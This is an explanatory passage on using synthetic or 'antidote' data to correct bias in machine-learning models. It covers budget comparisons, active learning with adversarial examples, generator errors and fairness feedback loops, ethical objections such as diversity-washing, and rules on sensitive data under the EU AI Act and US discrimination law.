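The argument depends on the generator having learned only from D. A pretrained generator such as Stable Diffusion can add facts from its own training data. People can also add their own knowledge. For example, a developer who swaps "he" and "she" and keeps the label adds the judgement that gender should not affect the answer, which would not have come from the data alone. In salutary labelling, the extra information comes from the validation set.

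Even where the premise holds, the argument shows only that V adds no facts. V can still help, because a training algorithm does not make the best possible use of the facts in D and may be pursuing the wrong goal. For example, copying records from a small group adds no facts, but it can reduce the model's errors for that group. Generated photographs also made image classifiers more robust, even when the generator had learned from the same photographs as the classifier. So the argument is a good reason not to expect antidote data to answer open questions about people, but it does not show that such data will have no effect.

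### Real and generated data at equal budgets

A generator with outside knowledge can add information, but the developer might do better to use the generator's training data directly. Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* with Stable Diffusion, which learned from LAION-2B, about two billion captioned images from the internet. They fine-tuned image classifiers either on pictures that Stable Diffusion generated for the task or on relevant real pictures retrieved from LAION-2B. The generated pictures helped on some tasks, but the retrieved ones always did as well or better. This was partly because the generated pictures contained artefacts and got details wrong that mattered for the task.

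This is what we should expect from the information argument, since all of Stable Diffusion's information about the world came from its training data. Retrieval is therefore an important baseline for any method that uses a pretrained generator, but it isn't always possible. Many companies do not publish their generators' training data, and a collection may contain no picture of the combination a developer needs.

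Other comparisons depend on what "equal budget" means. Comparing equal numbers of examples is fair when both kinds cost about the same, as with the edited and newly written sentence pairs for natural language inference. But if a real label costs $2 and a generated example costs one cent, comparing equal numbers puts the generated ones at an unfair disadvantage, because $200 buys either 100 real examples or 20,000 generated ones.

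The budget can also be computing time. Wu, Song and colleagues trained robust image classifiers for the same amount of time on either real or generated photographs. The classifiers trained on generated photographs did much better, but those photographs came from a set of 50 million, while the others saw the same 50,000 real ones repeatedly. So the result does not show that a generated image is worth as much as a new real one.

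### Combining the two

Active learning can also be combined with artificial examples. In *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification*, Spiegelman, Amir and Katz (2025) obtain a label for a real image, then add up to ten adversarial examples near it and give them the same label. They find these examples with a formal verifier, a program that can search a whole region around an image and either return an input the model gets wrong or prove that none exists. After finding one, they exclude a small area around it so that the next search can't return nearly the same example.

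They compared the verifier with FGSM, a quick attack that alters each image in a single direction. The table shows accuracy, from 0 to 1, averaged over the whole labelling process on three image collections.

| Which images to label | No artificial examples | FGSM | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.633 | 0.660 | 0.664 |
| BADGE | 0.642 | 0.669 | 0.679 |

Adding artificial examples improved the result about three times as much as choosing the images carefully. FGSM, an attack that takes little compute, also produced most of this gain. The verifier had a clearer advantage on CIFAR-10, where random choice scored 0.371 without artificial examples, 0.370 with FGSM and 0.388 with the verifier. Spiegelman and colleagues think the verifier's examples helped more because they were more varied.

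The researchers measured accuracy on ordinary test images, so the experiment does not show that the models became more robust to attack. The models given artificial examples also trained on up to eleven times as many images per label. The comparison is fair for a developer whose main expense is labelling, but it does not count the verifier's computing, which is much more than a simple attack needs. If the verifier finds nothing near an image, the method searches a wider area, where the copied label is less certain to be right.

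Videcrantz and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *ActiveAugment*, apply the selection rules of active learning to artificial examples directly. Developers of image classifiers often train on rotated, flipped or darkened copies of their images, usually chosen at random. ActiveAugment makes one copy with each kind of change and keeps the one that troubles the current model most. The score of a copy is

(how far the change moves the image's internal features ÷ the average for that kind of change) × the model's uncertainty about the copy.

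If darkening an image moves its features by the average amount and leaves an uncertainty of 0.2, the score is 0.2. If rotating it moves them by 1.5 times the average and leaves an uncertainty of 0.5, the score is 0.75, so the model trains on the rotated copy along with the original. The program chooses again at every training step, so it isn't limited to correcting an earlier model's weaknesses, as a fixed set would be.

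On eight datasets of everyday and medical images, the method beat three standard ways of choosing changes when tested on images altered in controlled ways. The advantage was largest when few images had labels. Some of it may have come from the training objective rather than the selection, because the objective also made the features of images with the same label more similar.

The developer still has to decide which changes preserve the label. A flipped digit may no longer be a digit, and flipping a medical image may put an organ on the wrong side. A bad choice would do more harm here than with random selection, because a change that destroys the evidence for the label also tends to make the model uncertain, so the program would pick it often.

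### Which approach fits

Buying labels makes the most sense when they are cheap and the developer has a large, varied pool to choose from. Labels are expensive in lending because the bank has to make a loan and wait to learn whether the applicant repays. Suppose the bank earns $100 when a borrower repays and loses $500 when one defaults. Lending to an applicant with a 45% chance of repaying then costs it 0.55 × $500 − 0.45 × $100 = $230 on average, and 100 such labels cost $23,000. Artificial borrowers cost almost nothing, but if the bank doesn't know how reliably seasonal workers repay, it can find out only by making real loans, and $23,000 may be a reasonable price.

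If a bank already has good evidence that a group of borrowers repays, but the model ignores it because the group is small, making new loans to get more labels is an expensive solution. Reweighting or antidote data can make the model use the existing evidence. New labels are also unnecessary for establishing a rule the developer already wants to enforce, such as that a user's stated opinion should not change the answer to a sum. A template can produce as many examples of the rule as training requires.

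The choice of method also depends on who or what can label the data. Active learning suits human labellers because they can label real photographs and plausible text, while instruments can handle queries that would make no sense to a person. If no labeller is available, the remaining options are self-labelling and antidote data, but both still need some trustworthy labelled examples to test the result. Labelling test examples from rare groups may be the best use of a small budget, since a gap measured on a handful of people can easily be due to chance.

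## Errors, feedback and legal limits of invented data

Developers usually want artificial examples for groups with few real ones, but those groups also give a generator the least data to learn from. It may memorise the few members in its training data and produce near copies of them. It may also exaggerate traits they happened to share, which amounts to inventing a stereotype.

Suppose a tenth of all repayers in group B are self-employed, and the bank has records of only 20 of the group's repayers. There is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that none of the 20 is self-employed. A generator trained on such a sample could produce thousands of group B repayers who all have employers. In the bank model's training data, these records would look like strong evidence for a pattern that arose by chance.

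### How a generator's errors reach the trained model

Van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023), in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, measured how such errors affect a classifier. They trained the generator CTGAN on real records, trained classifiers only on its output, and tested them on real records. As a remedy, they trained the generator 20 times from different random starting points, trained one classifier on each synthetic dataset, and averaged the predictions. Different generators are unlikely to make all the same mistakes, so some of the errors should cancel out. The table shows the AUC.

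| Training data | Census incomes | Covid-19 patients | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.870 | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| One synthetic dataset | 0.821 | 0.869 | 0.889 |
| One synthetic dataset, 20 classifiers | 0.837 | 0.895 | 0.897 |
| 20 synthetic datasets merged into one | 0.852 | 0.895 | 0.912 |
| 20 synthetic datasets, one classifier each | 0.889 | 0.942 | 0.929 |

For most of the small patient categories in the Covid-19 data, the classifier trained on a single synthetic dataset did worse than the one trained on real records. The averaged classifiers did better than both. Part of their advantage over real data probably comes from the averaging, since averaging 20 classifiers trained on one synthetic dataset also helped a little. All 20 generators learned from the same records, so if the bank's sample contains no self-employed repayers, none of the generators will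 have learned to produce them.

These experiments replaced the real data, whereas antidote data are added to them. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) treats replacing and augmenting real data as separate uses, each with its own limits. Keeping the real records should dilute a generator's errors across the whole dataset, but it helps little in a tiny cell, such as the one Ma and colleagues enlarged from 30 people to nearly 3,000.

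Testing a classifier on synthetic records can hide the errors it learned from the generator, because the test records contain the same errors. On prostate cancer records, van Breugel and colleagues estimated a score of 0.877 from synthetic test data, but the classifier scored 0.711 on real patients. Synthetic tests can also underestimate performance. On the Covid-19 data, the synthetic estimate was 0.832 and the real score was 0.912.

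Synthetic tests can also lead a developer to choose the wrong type of model. Of seven types tested on the cancer records, logistic regression did best on real patients but came fourth on the synthetic test, where XGBoost came first. Testing each classifier on data from the other generators restored the correct order, although the scores varied a lot between runs. This method is useful for an analyst who has no access to real records, but a developer of antidote data can test on real records instead.

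Treating synthetic records as real observations also distorts statistical conclusions. In *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023) found that analysts who do this underestimate their uncertainty, as in the example of the ten seasonal workers. An existing correction did not solve the problem for generators based on deep neural networks.

A generator trained on balanced data can still produce unbalanced output. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained a generator on FairFace, a collection of photographs balanced by race and gender, but it failed to produce adequate samples of any racial group except white people. Developers should therefore check the generated examples for each group, even if the real data contain many of its members.

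### Training on the output of earlier models

A generator that slightly underproduces a group may do little harm in one round, but the error compounds if later generators learn from its output. Suppose group B makes up 20% of the real data, and each generator produces only 80% as many members of group B as its training data contained. The group's share falls to 16% after one round, 6.6% after five and 2.1% after ten. A very small group can also disappear by chance. If one round produces no members of the group, later generators have no examples of it to learn from.

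Labels can drift too. Suppose 70% of applicants with a certain set of features repay. If a model labels all of them "repaid" because that is the most likely answer, the next model learns a repayment rate of 100%. If the first model instead labels each applicant "repaid" with a probability of 70%, the rate stays about the same. *Data Feedback Loops* found that the growth of bias is closely linked to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

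Wyllie and colleagues simulated both kinds of drift with two sets of digit images, coloured to create two artificial groups, and two sets of face images, CelebA and FairFace. In the first simulation, each classifier learned from generated images that the previous classifier had labelled. Accuracy on the digits fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations, and the fairness gaps widened. On FairFace, where the classifiers had to recognise gender, accuracy fell to the level of guessing within ten generations, but the drop was small because the first classifier had been right only 57% of the time.

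In the second simulation, each generator learned from the previous generator's images. The images became useless for training classifiers after about 15 generations for the easier digits, five for the harder ones, and between one and five for the faces. On CelebA, the gender the researchers treated as the minority eventually disappeared from the generated images.

The drift did not always favour the majority, however. The FairFace images deteriorated but kept their balance of groups. One set of digits converged on a shape like an 8, which changed the balance of labels but hardly affected the balance of colours. Wyllie and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations were a worst case, because all the synthetic data came from the immediately preceding model.

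A developer could easily miss the problem. When the researchers compared each classifier in the first simulation with the labels from its predecessor, it appeared nearly 100% accurate, with no gap in error rates between the groups. They could see how far the chain had drifted only by comparing it with the original data.

### A test with biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, looked for similar drift in a language model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. They then had the model generate new biographies, trained it on them, and repeated the process. In one version the model completed the openings of real biographies, and in the other it wrote whole biographies after being shown three real examples.

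The fairness gap in the table summarises how differently the model recognised the professions of men and women, and lower is better. The knowledge score is the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question.

| Round | Gap, completed openings | Knowledge | Gap, whole biographies | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
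| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

The gap widened in the first round, when the model had lost almost none of its knowledge. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that unfairness can grow before the usual signs of deterioration appear. They also note that the model became steadily better at predicting its training text, but this is weak evidence that it seemed healthy, because the model had generated most of the text in each round.

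With whole biographies, the gap eventually narrowed almost to its starting size. This does not show that the model had recovered, because by then its knowledge score was no better than guessing and its accuracy at recognising professions had fallen from 80% to 72%.

The drift also occurred when the researchers started each round from a fresh model instead of retraining the same one, and used the latest model only to write the text. The final gaps were then 17.9 for completed openings and 18.9 for whole biographies. Training on the human-written biographies had already raised the gap from 10.3 to 13.2 before any synthetic training. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of text, so larger models may behave differently.

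### Keeping real data and balancing the rest

Keeping real data in each training set can limit the drift. In the example of the shrinking group, if half of each training set is original records, Group B's share of the generated data settles at about 13% instead of falling toward zero. The original records restore some of what each generator loses.

In experiments, Wyllie and colleagues likewise found that training on equal parts of real and synthetic data greatly slowed the deterioration. Proskurina and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Gerstgrasser and colleagues and by Kazdan and colleagues, showing that enough human data can prevent collapse or make it milder. However, these studies mostly measured models' general quality, which can hold steady while a gap widens. The real data may also change over time. If people stop using a model that serves them badly, as in the simulation by Hashimoto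 and colleagues, even a dataset of real records will contain fewer of them each year.

Developers can also curate the synthetic data. Wyllie and colleagues tested a method called STAR, which tries to balance the cells in each training batch. For a batch of 100 with four cells, it might draw 125 examples and try to pick 25 from each cell. If the rarest cell makes up 8% of the examples drawn, only ten are available, and STAR fills the remaining places at random. Ten is more than the eight an ordinary batch would contain on average, but far fewer than the 25 needed for balance.

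When STAR was applied to the chain of classifiers, it narrowed the gap in favourable predictions on three of the four datasets. It failed on FairFace because the first generator had produced too few usable faces from most racial groups. When STAR was applied to the generators, it preserved the balance of groups and labels better, but sometimes lowered accuracy. On the harder digits, its results were less fair than those from balancing the classifiers' batches, possibly because repeatedly selecting the same rare examples exposes them to more rounds of error.

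Antidote data can create a feedback loop if a developer trains the next generator on a dataset that still contains the old artificial records. Adding antidote data once to a set of real records does not create one. The developer can avoid the loop by marking every artificial record and always generating new ones from the real data. Companies that collect text or pictures from the internet can't do this reliably, because other people's synthetic content is usually unmarked.

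### Can invented people represent a group?

Critics also object to synthetic diversity on ethical grounds. In *Real Risks of Fake Data*, Whitney and Norman (2024) warn of "diversity-washing", in which synthetic data seem to answer criticism of a dataset but change it only superficially. Their example is FaceSynthetics, a Microsoft dataset of 100,000 computer-generated faces based on scans of 511 people. Only 30 of the scans were of Black men, and several other groups had even fewer. The software varied hair, expression and clothing to produce nearly 200 faces per scan on average. A group can therefore have thousands of faces derived from a few dozen people, in combinations that a designer chose.

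One of the two had run into a similar problem when using commercial software to build a test of facial recognition systems. The software was set to choose race at random, but most of the faces it returned were white. It had no variants for Asian people, Middle Eastern people or Black women. The balance of men and women was correct, so the dataset looked diverse at first glance.

Whitney and Norman's second concern is consent. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies that collected data deceptively to delete the data and the models trained on them. Synthetic data can make it much harder to trace a model back to the people whose data it used. Those people also lose what influence they had, and the designers of the synthetic data decide what a member of the group looks like.

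Defenders reply that collecting real data has drawbacks too. *In Defense of Synthetic Data* (2019) argues that altered data can protect individuals and keep bias in the original records from reaching a model. IBM used public photographs of real people for a facial recognition dataset called "Diversity in Faces", and people sued it under an Illinois privacy law for not getting their written consent. Whitney and Norman themselves note that collecting data about disadvantaged communities can expose them to more surveillance.

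Synthetic data do not guarantee privacy, because a generator may reproduce the records of real people in its training data. The risk is greatest for small groups, where the generator has only a few people's records to learn from.

Both sides can be right, because they are mostly answering different questions. Artificial records may help the bank's model use existing evidence about seasonal workers, but the bank can't use those records to find out whether it asks these workers the right questions about their income. It could find out by talking to some of them. The criticism would be fair if a bank presented its artificial borrowers as proof that it had included the group.

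Disclosure would help to prevent such claims. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a report on a panel of journal editors, one panellist said that researchers should disclose their use of synthetic data, compare the data with real data, and check that they suit the purpose. Whitney and Norman go further and suggest letting communities create the synthetic data that represent them. They still consider their own use of synthetic faces justified, because the test was meant to keep unfounded claims about facial recognition out of criminal cases.

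### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

Under the original Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as many of those used in hiring and lending, could process sensitive personal data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted that paragraph and moved the rule to a new Article 4a.

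The new article also applies to companies and public bodies that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems and models. In these cases, the bias must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. The regulation gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits. While legislators were debating the proposal, the EU's data protection authorities listed this extension among their main concerns, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. They argued that simplifying the rules must not weaken the protection of personal data.

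*Article 4a* of the Artificial Intelligence Act keeps strict conditions on using sensitive data to detect and correct bias. An organisation must show that it can't do this effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", and record why. It must secure the sensitive data, limit their reuse, control who has access, and give no access to other parties. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends. Outside the high-risk rules, the article permits this work but does not require it.

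The permission in Article 4a of the AI Act already applies. The privacy association IAPP reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The tracker Digital Policy Alert lists 2 February 2025, which is the start date of the chapter containing Article 4a, but the article did not exist then. Legislators wanted providers to be able to correct bias while they prepare for the high-risk rules, which start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

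The rule affects some kinds of antidote data more than others. The sensitive data it covers include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not gender or age. A European bank can therefore balance its records by gender under ordinary data protection law, but to balance them by ethnicity it needs Article 4a or another exception, such as explicit consent. Swapping group terms in text requires no personal data, so a developer who could correct a bias that way would probably have to try it before using sensitive data.

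Cell balancing is harder to fit into the rule because the generator must imitate real members of each group. Measuring the gap also requires knowing which groups real people belong to. A developer has a good argument that synthetic data alone is not enough for this, because van Breugel and colleagues found errors in synthetic tests.

Article 4a also bans access by other parties, so sending records marked with ethnicity to an outside company that builds generators would probably break it. The data must be deleted afterwards, which makes it difficult to check later versions of the model. The developer might want to keep the artificial records, but if some of them are near copies of real people's records, keeping them could defeat the purpose of the deletion. Article 4a has no rule for artificial records made from sensitive data.

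### Group membership in US law

Under US discrimination law, it matters whether an organisation treats people differently because of their group. In employment, federal law forbids adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex, so an employer could not close a gap in a hiring test by setting separate cut-offs. With antidote data, every applicant faces the same model and cut-off, which makes the method easier to defend, but the developer still uses group membership to decide which records to add.

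Both sides can draw arguments from the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the scores. It also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Adding data before a model makes any decisions resembles designing a test, while retraining a model because of the racial pattern in its decisions looks more like discarding results. The case concerned an exam, so it does not settle how courts should treat training data.

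A company can also face legal action over a model's effects, regardless of the data used to train it. Whitney and Norman describe the FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system falsely flagged people in certain protected groups as likely criminals. The FTC treated this as an unfair business practice. Synthetic training data might have made it harder to show that the company had collected data deceptively, but it would not have excused the false accusations.
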